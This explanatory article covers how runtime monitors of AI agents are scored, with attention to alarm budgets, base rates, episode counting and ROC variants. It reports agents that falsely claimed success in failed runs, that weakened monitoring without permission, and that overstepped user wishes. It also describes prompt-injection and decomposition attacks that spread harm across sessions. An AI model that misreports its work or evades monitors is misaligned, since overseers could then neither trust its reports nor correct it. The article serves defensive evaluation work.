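# Alarm budget versus miss rate in the runtime monitoring of AI agents

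## What a runtime monitor does and why accuracy misjudges it

A runtime monitor is a program, often itself a language model, that scores what an AI agent does while the agent works or soon afterwards, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a set threshold. The agent is a language model running in a loop. At each step it reads the record so far and produces either text or a tool call, such as a shell command or an email, and the tool's output is added to the record. Since the tools act on real systems, an agent can delete a database or send out a password long before anyone reads the transcript. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) describes the remedy as automated monitoring that tracks behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and halts the agent or brings in a person. Partnership on AI also warns that a badly calibrated monitor will either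 overwhelm its operators or miss critical failures.

The signal that a run has gone wrong has to come from outside the agent, because the agent may not report its own failures. In *CURA* (2026), a study of an agent that operates a desktop computer, the agent claimed to have finished in 64 of 71 failed runs and declared a failure in none.

Accuracy is the share of cases a monitor gets right. When harm is rare, a monitor that never raises an alarm can have higher accuracy than one that catches most of the harm.

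### From the record to an alarm

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) divides a monitor into a view (which parts of the record it takes in), a cadence (at which messages it produces a score) and a scoring function. One of the paper's monitors uses only the agent's current message, while another uses the whole conversation up to that point. The score, from 1 to 10, is the average of several samples from a language model.

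A monitor's input can also be a model's internal activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the activations of Google's Gemini model to detect users asking for help with cyberattacks. Running a probe adds very little computation because the model produces those activations anyway.

The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score reaches it. (Some monitors score safety instead of suspicion, so they raise the alarm when the score first falls below the threshold, as in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* by Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026).) A session of fifty actions may produce fifty scores, so the monitor also needs a rule for combining them, and "alarm at the first crossing" is one such rule. This is why Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to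 Alarm Policies*, stresses that an operator deploys a score, an aggregation rule and a threshold together. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless work. Pramod and colleagues use the threshold to match the monitor's sensitivity to the number of false alarms people have time to review.

After an alarm, the system may just log it, send the session to a reviewer (a person or a stronger model), or pause the agent until someone answers. It may also block the action, which requires checking the action before it runs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents did, separates checks before, during and after execution for this reason. Responses can also be chained. Kramár and colleagues rely on the probe for clear cases at both ends of its scale and pass uncertain cases in the middle to a full language model.

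Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a blocking monitor, a classifier that checks risky actions before they run (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, 2026). When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. The system stops and calls the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one retry, so the operator can tolerate many of them. At the company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and no review team could read that many at scale.

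Anthropic takes that 10% as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. The figure isn't enough to show this, because it combines justified and mistaken blocks. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a production defence system for agents, points out that block rates are not estimates of either false alarms or misses. Estimating those errors requires someone to establish which cases were harmful.

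### Four outcomes on one day's traffic

Suppose an operator runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, each 50 actions long, and 20 of them contain a harmful episode. A harmful episode is one connected stretch of behaviour that the monitor should catch, and it counts once no matter how many actions it spans. The reviewers can read about 210 sessions a day. These numbers are illustrative.

An alarm sends a whole session to a reviewer, so the session is the review unit. The base rate, the share of review units that contain a harmful episode, is 20 in 100,000, or 0.02%.

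Now give the operator a monitor that catches 12 of the 20 episodes and raises 200 false alarms. Every session falls into one of four boxes:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful episode | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Harmless | 200 | 99,780 | 99,980 |
| Total | 212 | 99,788 | 100,000 |

The rates differ mainly in their denominators. The miss rate, written *n*, is the share of harmful episodes that raise no alarm: 8 of 20, or 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags: 200 of 99,980, or 0.20%. The alarm fraction, written τ, is the share of all sessions that the monitor flags, harmful or not: 212 of 100,000, or 0.212%. The alarm budget is the largest alarm fraction or number of alarms that the operator can review. Here it is about 210 sessions, roughly the number that the monitor flags.

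Precision is the fraction of alarms that are real. Of the 212 alarms, 12 are real, so precision is 5.7%, or about one real episode for every 18 sessions a reviewer opens. Even with precision this low, reviewers find twelve harmful episodes a day, whereas they would find about one every 24 days if they picked 212 sessions a day at random.

### The silent monitor wins on accuracy

A monitor that never raises an alarm misclassifies 20 sessions and classifies 99,980 correctly, so its accuracy is 99.98%. The monitor that catches 12 episodes classifies 12 + 99,780 = 99,792 sessions correctly, an accuracy of 99.79%. An operator who went by accuracy alone would therefore switch off the monitor that catches episodes.

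The silent monitor makes one error per harmful episode. A working monitor removes one error with each episode it catches and adds one with each false alarm, so it is more accurate than the silent monitor only if its correct alarms outnumber its false ones, meaning its precision is above one half. On this traffic, even a monitor that caught all 20 harmful episodes in a day would be less accurate than the silent one if it raised 21 or more false alarms.

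Tornado forecasting had the same problem. In 1884 John Finley, a US Army sergeant, began issuing twice-daily tornado forecasts for eighteen regions of the United States. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page by the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, lists 2,803 forecasts. Of these, 100 predicted a tornado and 28 of those were right, while 51 tornadoes occurred in all. Finley was right 96.6% of the time. A critic noticed that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time, though it would have missed all 51 tornadoes.

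In Finley's table, 72 of the 100 tornado forecasts were wrong, which meteorologists call a false alarm *ratio* of 72%. The false alarm *rate* divides the same 72 by the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, which gives 2.6%. Confusing the two would misjudge the forecasts by a factor of almost thirty.

The same thing can happen with a modern agent monitor. Anthropic measured its two-stage classifier's false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls and its misses on a small sample of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. The fast first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overstepping actions. Adding a slower second stage, which re-examines whatever the first one flags, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If overstepping actions are rare, accuracy is almost exactly one minus the false-alarm rate, so it would rise from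 about 91.5% to about 99.6% without revealing that the miss rate had more than doubled. The trade may well be a good one for users who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, as Anthropic argues.

### The base-rate argument

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the classic statement of this problem for computer security, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and has about two break-ins a day, each affecting about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, of which about 2 are intrusions. One security officer, probably with other duties, handles the alarms.

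Axelsson then asked how likely it is that an alarm indicates a real intrusion, which is precision under another name. Write *b* for the base rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Bayes' theorem gives

precision = *b*(1 − *n*) / [*b*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

When *b* is tiny, the harmless term dominates the denominator unless *f* is tiny too. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, 66% of alarms are real. If detection falls to 70%, 58% still are. With perfect detection but a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, there are 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance, and that one should measure false alarms against the expected number of intrusions, not the number of harmless events.

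On such traffic, a session without an alarm is nearly always harmless, whatever the detector does. In the example day above, 99.992% of the sessions without an alarm are harmless, but the figure is 99.98% even with the silent monitor, so a high percentage here is no reassurance that the detector works.

The probability calculation is beyond dispute, but how people respond to false alarms is less certain. Axelsson expected officers to start ignoring alarms if even half were false, but no one had tested this experimentally in intrusion detection, and his estimate relied on studies of control rooms in power stations and factories. If that expectation holds for people reviewing agents, a precision of 5.7% is far too low. To reach 50% while still catching 12 episodes, the monitor could raise only 12 false alarms a day, a false alarm rate of 0.012%.

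How much this matters depends on the base rate, which test sets misrepresent. One part of the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues has 582 harmful records and 583 harmless ones. Because misuse is rare outside a benchmark, they avoid F1, a common score that combines precision with the share of harm caught and so shifts with the base rate. They instead report the share caught at a false-alarm rate below 10%. That is a sensible way to compare monitors, but on the example traffic a 10% false-alarm rate would mean nearly 10,000 false alarms a day for reviewers who can read 210 sessions.

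Harm can be more common than one session in 5,000. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real transcripts from the public SWE-chat dataset and internal coding-agent traffic. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, the agent had severely weakened some monitoring or review process without permission. The table keeps the example monitor's miss rate at 40% and its false-alarm rate at 0.2%, and varies only the base rate.

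| Traffic | Base rate | Accuracy of silence | Accuracy of the monitor | Precision of the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split test set | 50% | 50% | 79.9% | 99.7% |
| Coding sessions, severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 85.3% |
| Example traffic | 0.02% | 99.98% | 99.79% | 5.7% |
| Axelsson's network | 0.002% | 99.998% | 99.80% | 0.6% |

This monitor is more accurate than one that never raises an alarm if the base rate is above about one session in 300, and less accurate if it is below that. The calculation assumes that both error rates stay the same across different kinds of traffic, which they often won't.

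### What should take its place

Accuracy counts a missed episode the same as a needless review, and hardly any operator would agree to that. One alternative is to weight the errors. Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, in which the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as the miss rate. These weights apply to rates, not to counts. On the example traffic, one miss raises the miss rate by a twentieth, while one false alarm raises the false-alarm rate by about a hundred-thousandth, so one miss weighs as much as about 500 false alarms. By that measure, the example monitor scores far better than one that never raises an alarm. But the result depends on the chosen weights, and an operator who can do only 210 reviews still can't tell from the weighted sum whether the alarms will fit within that limit.

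Precision alone is also inadequate. A monitor that raised one alarm a day, always on the most blatant case, would have perfect precision but miss 19 out of 20 episodes.

Judging a monitor therefore takes two numbers, one for the harm that gets through and one for the burden of alarms. The first can be the miss rate or its complement, the share caught. The second can be the false-alarm rate or the alarm fraction. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that are flagged for review, and it is the horizontal axis of the ROC curve, the standard plot in machine learning. The alarm fraction is the share of all sessions that are flagged, and it is the horizontal axis of the Molchan diagram, which comes from earthquake prediction. On the example traffic the two are nearly equal, at 0.200% and 0.212%. At the 1.9% base rate of the coding sessions, the same monitor would have a false-alarm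 rate of 0.2% and an alarm fraction of 1.3%. An operator can count the alarm fraction from the logs, while the false-alarm rate requires knowing which sessions were harmless. But the alarm fraction changes with the base rate, even if the monitor stays the same. Should accuracy be replaced by the share caught and the false-alarm rate, or by the miss rate and the alarm fraction?

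## Deciding what counts as one alarm and one episode

All four of these rates divide one count by another, so the operator has to decide what to count before choosing between them. That decision can change which monitor looks better. Stein, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, compared two monitors, built on the same language model, on batches of 100 agent runs. Some batches had a few cheating runs mixed in with honest ones. At telling which batches contained cheating, a simple monitor that reads one run at a time did better than a more elaborate one, scoring 1.00 against 0.96. At picking out the cheating runs within a batch it did worse, scoring 0.79 against 0.89. (The score is average precision, which is 1 when every harmful item ranks above every harmless one.)

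### Choosing the review unit

The review unit should depend on what happens after an alarm. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which tests a probe on agents that may leak information, separates two cases. If each flag sends one tool call to a reviewer, the share of calls flagged is the workload. If a flag halts the agent, the relevant measure is the share of runs with at least one flag.

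A single action is a sensible unit for a blocking monitor like Claude Code's, because a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. People can rarely judge a shell command without seeing the request that led to it, so the session is usually a better unit for human review, and the example uses it.

Many systems rerun a task when it fails, and the reviewer may then get all the attempts together, so the unit sometimes has to be larger than one attempt. Gao treated ten attempts at one task as a single unit, then varied the number of attempts, resetting the threshold each time to keep false alarms within 5%. A text-based monitor caught 5 of 14 harmful cases with one attempt per task and 2 of 38 with ten. The numbers are small, and the set of harmful cases changed with the number of attempts, but a result for single attempts can't be carried over to a system that retries.

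An agent that runs for weeks has no natural sessions, so its operator might divide the running time into hours. The operator then needs a rule for counting an episode only once if it continues into the next hour. Busy hours will also produce more false alarms than quiet ones, because the monitor has more chances to raise them.

### How false alarms compound

Suppose a harmless session gives the monitor *k* chances to raise an alarm, and at each one it does so with probability *p*. If the chances are independent, the probability of no alarm at all is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the probability of at least one is

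session false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 5% and *k* = 10, this is 40.1%. In the example's 50-action sessions, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of actions would flag 4.9% of harmless sessions, or about 4,900 a day, and reviewers can read only 210. To keep false alarms to 200 a day, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one action in 25,000.

Alarms within a session usually aren't independent, and without independence the per-action rate only sets limits on the session rate. The session rate can't be below *p*, since a flag on any one action is enough to flag the session. It can't be above *kp* (or 1), because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. Gao points out that both limits are attainable. The rate is *p* if either all of a session's actions are flagged or none are, and *kp* if no session ever gets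 more than one flag. In the example, anywhere from 100 to 5,000 sessions a day could be flagged, so an operator who knows only the per-action rate can't plan the reviewers' work.

Flags do cluster, though perhaps less than an operator would hope. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, the nominal flag rate was 5% per call. If flags were independent, 69% of the runs would have had at least one, and the measured figure was 59%. A monitor that halted the agent at every flag would be useless at that setting. A stricter threshold was meant to halt at most one in twenty of the runs where the agent refused to leak. With it, the probe flagged 0.1% of the calls in those runs, but it caught 10 of 38 leaking runs by their first leak.

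Clustering also determines how much work the operator saves by merging repeated alarms. A monitor that flags 0.1% of the example's five million daily actions produces 5,000 flags. If the flags are independent, they fall in about 4,900 sessions, and merging those in the same session saves almost nothing. If they come in bunches of ten within a session, merging leaves 500 alarms. Merging too freely is risky, however, because if a reviewer clears a session at action 10 and the system adds a new flag at action 45 to the closed alarm, nobody will look at the new flag. The system should therefore stop adding flags to an alarm once the reviewer has closed it.

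### When an alarm has caught an episode

Under the loosest rule, any alarm in a session that contains a harmful episode counts as a detection. An alarm set off by a harmless command at action 3 would then count as catching a theft at action 45. The rule is fair if the reviewer reads the whole session, but not if the reviewer sees only the flagged action.

Researchers who detect epileptic seizures in brain recordings have had to settle the same question. Dan, Pale and colleagues (2024) propose common rules in *SzCORE*. An alarm counts as a detection if it overlaps any part of the period from 30 seconds before a seizure to 60 seconds after it. The rules allow this margin because even experts find it hard to mark exactly where a seizure starts and stops. Events less than 90 seconds apart count as one, and events longer than five minutes are split.

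The required overlap can greatly change the measured detection rate. *MCLF* (2026), a study of one seizure detector, reports that the detector caught 100% of seizures when any overlap was enough, 93.8% when the overlap had to last 30 seconds, and 56.4% when it had to last 60. False detections stayed at about one an hour throughout. No detector can meet the 60-second requirement on a seizure shorter than a minute.

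A lenient rule can give even random alarms a high score. For years, researchers looking for anomalies in time series such as server or spacecraft data used a rule called point adjustment, which credits a detector with every point in an anomaly if it flags any of them. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, reproduced an earlier finding that random scores do very well under this rule, with an F1 of 0.89 out of 1 on synthetic data. The compounding formula explains why. A detector that flags 1% of points at random has a 64% chance of hitting an anomaly of 101 points, the median length in Lyu's main dataset. When it does, it is credited with 101 correct detections, even if it flagged only one of those points.

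The same mistake can occur in agent monitoring whenever catches and false alarms are counted in different units. Suppose a monitor flags 0.1% of actions at random, and each harmful episode lasts a whole 50-action session. The monitor catches 4.9% of the episodes, which looks 49 times better than chance when compared with the false-alarm rate of 0.1% per action. But the false-alarm rate per session is also 4.9%, so the monitor does no better than chance.

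Later rules are stricter. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes variants of point adjustment that give credit only if the alarm comes within the first few steps of the anomaly or covers some minimum share of it. *Precision and Recall for Time Series* (2018) lets the user divide credit between detecting an anomaly and the size and position of the overlap, with less credit if the alarm is in fragments. Lyu tested several of the replacements on 250 series and found that a single random run rarely came close to the best real detector. But under a rule lenient about alarms near an anomaly, the best of three random runs came close on a quarter of the series. Before trusting a matching rule, an operator can easily run the same check by scoring a random monitor and an always-on one several times.

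An operator could abuse a rule that accepts any overlap by using an always-on monitor, which raises one alarm at midnight and leaves it on all day. The alarm would overlap all 20 episodes, so the monitor would have no misses and no false alarms, but the reviewers would still have 100,000 sessions to read. Less obviously, a single alarm on a customer account with 400 sessions, three of them harmful, would count as three catches.

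Splitting long alarms, as Dan and colleagues do, removes most of the advantage. An hour-long alarm around a one-minute seizure becomes twelve alarms, at least ten of them false. Another remedy, used in the breathing study *Triaxial Accelerometry Sensor for Respiratory-Effort Phase Landmark Detection During Sleep* (2026), is to let each alarm match only one event. The all-day alarm would then catch one episode and miss 19. For agents, it seems simplest to measure each alarm by how much the reviewer has to read. The all-day alarm would have an alarm fraction of 100%, and the account alarm would count as 400 reviews.

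The opposite abuse is to count every action in an episode as a separate catch. Suppose 19 of the day's 20 episodes last two actions each and the other lasts 40. A monitor that flags only the long one catches 40 of 78 harmful actions, or 51%, but misses 95% of the episodes. *Merlion* (2021), which describes a software library for time series, criticises point adjustment for this bias towards long anomalies and offers a version that counts one correct detection per anomaly.

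Radiology has a well-developed method for this kind of counting, free-response ROC analysis, which applies to scans that may contain any number of lesions. *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules* (2016) sets out the rules of a competition to find nodules in lung scans, and those rules are a good model. A mark counts as a detection if its distance from the nodule's centre is within the nodule's radius. Several marks on one nodule count once, at the highest score, and marks on irrelevant findings don't affect the program's score. Evaluators of an agent monitor that looks for theft could likewise leave alarms on careless but honest work out of its score, although those alarms would still use up reviewers' time.

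Variants of the method handle other counting problems. One analysis in *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS* keeps only the highest-rated false mark in each case, which is equivalent to merging all the false flags in a session into one. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* gives the lesions in each patient weights that sum to one, so that patients with many lesions don't dominate the result. A session with five harmful episodes raises the same problem.

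### Marking where an episode starts and ends

These rules require marked episodes, but agent benchmarks often label only the run as a whole. *StepSafe* (2026) used a language model to add three marks to each harmful run: the first observable signal of trouble, the boundary that the agent crosses, and the last action at which someone could still have prevented the harm. The monitor should ask for confirmation between the signal and the boundary, and stop the agent from the boundary on. *DreamGuard* (2026) defines the start more narrowly, as the earliest proposed action that would cause a concrete hazard if carried out, which excludes actions that merely look sensitive.

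Suppose an agent searches for passwords at action 12 and emails them out at action 23. An alarm at action 15 is a catch if the episode's start, or onset, is the search. If the onset is the email, the alarm is premature and would count as false under a strict rule. The choice of onset makes no difference when scoring whole sessions, but it matters a great deal when judging whether alarms come in time.

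People can agree on such marks reasonably well. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), two reviewers checked 1,794 runs of coding agents and marked, among other things, where a chain of errors began. Their agreement on the main labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was between 0.78 and 0.94. But both reviewers worked from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have made their answers more alike. In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) had two models label the same runs and got a kappa of 0.82, but two models can also agree on a wrong label.

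Some runs can't be marked reliably. Both *StepSafe* and *DreamGuard* keep these unclear cases in the overall score and drop them from measures of timing. That is reasonable, but the dropped runs may well be those in which harm develops gradually, and those are probably harder for a monitor to judge too.

Operators also need a rule for when an episode ends. If an agent copies one secret, does twenty harmless things and copies another, an operator could count one episode or two. A fixed gap, like the 90 seconds used for seizures, is easy to apply. Grouping actions by their goal fits the idea of a connected stretch of behaviour better, but leaves more to the labeller's judgement.

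### Harm that shows only across sessions

Sometimes an episode spans several sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a real espionage campaign in which attackers split their work into innocent-looking tasks for Claude Code. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

Stein and colleagues call a set of runs that is harmful only in combination a witness set. For their misuse tests they built 50 cases on cyberattacks and 50 on biology. Each case mixes six requests with about 20 or 100 times as many unrelated ones. Each of the six looks harmless alone, but their answers together complete a harmful task. Their system, Meerkat, groups similar runs into clusters and has an agent search the clusters for a witness set. They compared it with several alternatives, including a monitor that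 scores each run alone and an agent that searches without clusters. The table gives the average precision for finding the six runs with the model Qwen3.5. The column for equal scores gives the average precision of a monitor that scores every run the same.

| Case | Equal scores | One run at a time | Agent without clusters | Meerkat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, 20 times as many harmless | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
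| Cyber, 100 times as many | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Biology, 20 times as many | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Biology, 100 times as many | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In three of the four rows, the scores from the monitor that reads one run at a time carry essentially no information about which runs matter. No threshold could fix this, because the evidence isn't contained in a single run.

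The evidence for Meerkat itself is weaker. Over these four rows and the same four with GPT-5.4 mini, it beats the best alternative in only four of eight, twice by a negligible margin, although the paper describes it as better than simpler approaches in every setting. Reading runs together also adds little when a single run is enough to reveal the harm. On a set of computer-use runs with covert sabotage, Meerkat scored 0.86 and the simple monitor 0.84.

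For harm of this kind, the campaign should count as one episode and the group of sessions as one alarm. A reviewer who sees only one of the six sessions will probably clear it, so the episode should count as caught only if the reviewer gets enough of them to see the harm. Each alarm then takes more reading, so reviewers who can read 210 sessions a day can check only 35 groups of six.

Brown and colleagues use a looser rule for a monitor that works on live traffic and can refuse requests. They count a campaign as caught if the monitor refuses any harmful request in it, but they count false alarms per harmless conversation. With 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, their monitor, which links related conversations, caught 65.8% of campaigns at a false-alarm rate of 1.47%. The best standard monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. The comparison is fair because the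 same rule applies to both monitors, but the rule inflates both catch rates. For example, refusing 1.47% of conversations at random would catch a campaign of ten conversations about 14% of the time.

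## Scoring with ROC curves and their variants

At a fixed threshold, a monitor has a single operating point, defined by the share of harm it catches and its false-alarm rate. Lowering the threshold raises both, so differences between two monitors at their default thresholds mostly reflect how cautiously their designers set them. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which comes from signal detection theory, avoids this problem by plotting the share of harm caught against the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

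### How the curve is built

Suppose a test set has two harmful sessions, with scores of 9 and 6, and three harmless ones, with scores of 8, 5 and 3. With the threshold above 9, the monitor flags nothing, so the curve starts at (0, 0). A threshold of 9 catches one of the two harmful sessions, and the curve goes up by a half. At 8, the monitor also flags a harmless session, and the curve goes right by a third. At 6, it catches the other harmful session, and the curve goes up to 1. At 5 and 3, it flags the remaining harmless sessions, and the curve moves right until it reaches (1, 1). Random scores would follow the diagonal on average.

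The area under this curve, the AUROC, is 5/6, or 0.83. Comparing pairs gives the same figure, because the harmful session has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless session. In general, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful unit scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half.

If the monitor raises its alarm the first time an action's score crosses the threshold, a session's score is the highest score of any action in it. Pramod and colleagues build their curves this way.

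### What AUROC averages over

Monitors A and B are invented examples. B is the monitor from the example day, where it catches 12 of 20 episodes with 200 false alarms. Each monitor's ROC curve joins the points below with straight lines and runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share caught by A | Share caught by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 200 | 30% | 60% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 90% | 75% |
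| 20% | 20,000 | 99% | 85% |

Reviewers can read only about 210 sessions a day, which limits the false-alarm rate to about 0.2%. At that rate, monitor B catches 12 of the 20 episodes and monitor A catches 6, even though A has the higher AUROC (0.967 versus 0.893) and would rank first on a leaderboard. The ROC curves cross at a false-alarm rate of 3.4%, where both monitors catch 70% of episodes, so A is the better choice only for an operator who can review more than about 3,400 false alarms a day.

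*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves an identity that helps explain the reversal. AUROC equals one minus the average share of harmless units that score above a harmful unit. With A, harmful sessions rank below an average of 3.3% of the harmless ones, or about 3,300 a day. With B, the average is 10.7%, or about 10,700 a day. B does better by the median, however, because its median harmful session ranks below about 170 harmless ones, compared with about 1,800 for A.

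B's average is so bad because each of its three lowest-ranked episodes has at least 20,000 harmless sessions above it. A's three lowest rank much higher, but each still has at least 4,600 harmless sessions above it, so reviewers who stop at 210 would never reach them. These bottom three episodes account for about 95% of A's lead in AUROC. The false-alarm rates that the operator can handle span only 0.002, and catching twice as many episodes throughout that range adds just 0.0003 to B's AUROC.

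The ranking of real detectors can reverse in the same way. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). On Llama 3, the detector with the highest average AUROC, 0.962, caught 17% of attacks at a nominal 1% false-alarm rate, while a simple probe with an AUROC of 0.938 caught 42%.

### Measuring only the low end

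The simplest remedy is to fix a false-alarm rate and report the share of attacks caught at that rate. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend doing this at 1%, separately for each type of attack, and keeping AUROC as a complementary measure of ranking.

False-alarm rates that low are hard to measure. The study measured false alarms on 500 real-user prompts, so a 1% rate means five false alarms and a 0.2% rate would mean one. The ROC curve can also be so steep that a small error in the false-alarm rate greatly changes the detection rate. For one type of jailbreak, a detector caught 11% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Reporting several neighbouring points on the curve is therefore safer than reporting one.

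The partial area does something similar by averaging the share caught over all false-alarm rates up to a chosen limit *m*. A perfect monitor has a partial area of *m*, and random scores have *m*²/2. The McClish correction rescales the result so that random scores still get 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1:

corrected area = ½ [1 + (area − *m*²/2) / (*m* − *m*²/2)].

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, advise against comparing classifiers by the full area under the ROC curve when their curves cross. They simulated two classifiers that were indistinguishable by full area but differed in partial area up to a 10% false-alarm rate.

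However, the ranking depends on the limit. With a limit of 0.2%, B scores 0.65 and A scores 0.57. With the 10% limit from that simulation, A scores 0.87 and B scores 0.85, because most of the range lies beyond the point where the curves cross. The ranking flips at about 7.6%. An operator should therefore set the limit near the false-alarm rate that reviewers can handle, since a conventional value like 10% can bring back the problem that the partial area was meant to solve.

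*The DET curve in assessment of detection task performance* (Martin, Doddington and colleagues, 1997) introduced the detection error trade-off (DET) plot for speaker and language recognition. The plot shows the miss rate against the false-alarm rate, with both axes on a scale that spreads out small rates so they are easier to see. The usual scale is the probit, which converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. On an axis from 0.1% to 50%, the range between 0.2% and 5% takes up about a tenth of the width on an ordinary scale and about 40% on a probit scale.

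The probit scale also tends to straighten the curves. If harmful and harmless scores both follow normal distributions, each error rate's probit changes linearly with the threshold, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line. Its slope depends on the spread of each group's scores. If two monitors' lines have different slopes, they will cross somewhere, and the crossing is much easier to see on this plot than in the corner of a ROC curve. To choose between the monitors, the operator still has to know which false-alarm rates fit the alarm budget.

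### Precision-recall curves and F1

A precision-recall curve plots precision against the share caught, which this literature calls recall. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argues for using it when positive cases are rare. In the paper's example, a classifier catches 60% of positives and wrongly flags 40% of negatives. Its precision is 0.6 on ten positives and ten negatives, but 0.33 on five positives and fifteen negatives. Both cases give the same point on the ROC curve, so someone looking only at that curve could easily overestimate the share of alarms that are real.

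This dependence on the base rate makes results from different datasets hard to compare. The precision of random scores equals the base rate, so the plot's baseline differs between datasets. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which tests probes that detect mistaken tool calls, divides the area under the curve by the base rate to compare models that make mistakes at different rates. But Richardson and colleagues found that neither dividing by the base rate nor subtracting it removes the dependence, because the base rate's effect varies with the shape of the curve.

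F1, calculated at a single threshold, also depends on the base rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table gives both measures for A and B, on an evenly split test set and on the example traffic, where one session in 5,000 is harmful. Each F1 score is the highest that any threshold achieves.

| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision-recall area, even split | 0.96 | 0.92 |
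| Precision-recall area, example traffic | 0.013 | 0.035 |
| Best F1, even split | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Best F1, example traffic | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Both measures rank A first on the test set and B first on the traffic. Someone who picked the monitor and threshold with the best F1 on the even split would choose A at a 5% false-alarm rate, giving reviewers about 5,000 false alarms a day.

McDermott and colleagues dispute the common advice to prefer the precision-recall area whenever positives are rare. They compare how much each measure rises when a model corrects the mistake of ranking a harmful unit just below a harmless one. AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the mistake is, but the precision-recall area rises more for mistakes near the top of the ranking, because it divides the false-alarm rate at each threshold by the share of all units flagged (the alarm fraction). The choice of measure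 should therefore depend on the use. Weighting the top of the ranking suits an operator who can review only a few units, while an operator who fears misses far more than false alarms should also care about mistakes lower down.

They also prove that, when positives are much rarer in one group than in another, the correction that most improves the area under the precision-recall curve tends to be in the group where positives are common. This suggests that tuning a monitor on that area could favour the kinds of work where harm is frequent and neglect those where it is rare.

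### A benchmark with a false-alarm budget

Because F1 depends on how much of a benchmark is harmful, Pramod and colleagues instead report the share of harmful transcripts caught when at most 10% of harmless ones raise an alarm. They add that operators set their thresholds by review capacity rather than by a target precision. Limiting the alarm rate on harmless traffic also lets an operator choose the threshold from the scores of harmless sessions alone, without knowing how common misuse is.

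The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts covering two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In a prompt injection, text in a tool's output, such as an email, tells the agent to do something the user never asked for. The harmless transcripts for the injection test contain the same malicious text, but the agent ignores it. These are the results for three monitors built on the model Gemma 4:

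| What the monitor reads and rates | Decomposition: AUROC | Decomposition: caught | Injection: AUROC | Injection: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message; the agent's action | 0.904 | 78% | 0.921 | 82% |
| Whole conversation; the intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 96% | 0.521 | no usable threshold |
| Whole conversation; the agent's action | 0.952 | 94% | 0.985 | 99.7% |

The monitor that rates intent reacts to the malicious text whether or not the agent obeys it. It gives 63% of the harmless injection transcripts the top score of 10. A threshold can't separate transcripts with equal scores, so any threshold that flags at least one transcript also flags at least 63% of the harmless injection transcripts.

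A monitor with a high AUROC can still fail to meet an alarm budget if too many harmless transcripts tie for the top score. One monitor has an AUROC of 0.925 on decomposition attacks but gives the top score to just over 10% of harmless transcripts, so no threshold meets the 10% limit. If the limit is 2%, five of the six combinations of monitor and attack in the table have no usable threshold.

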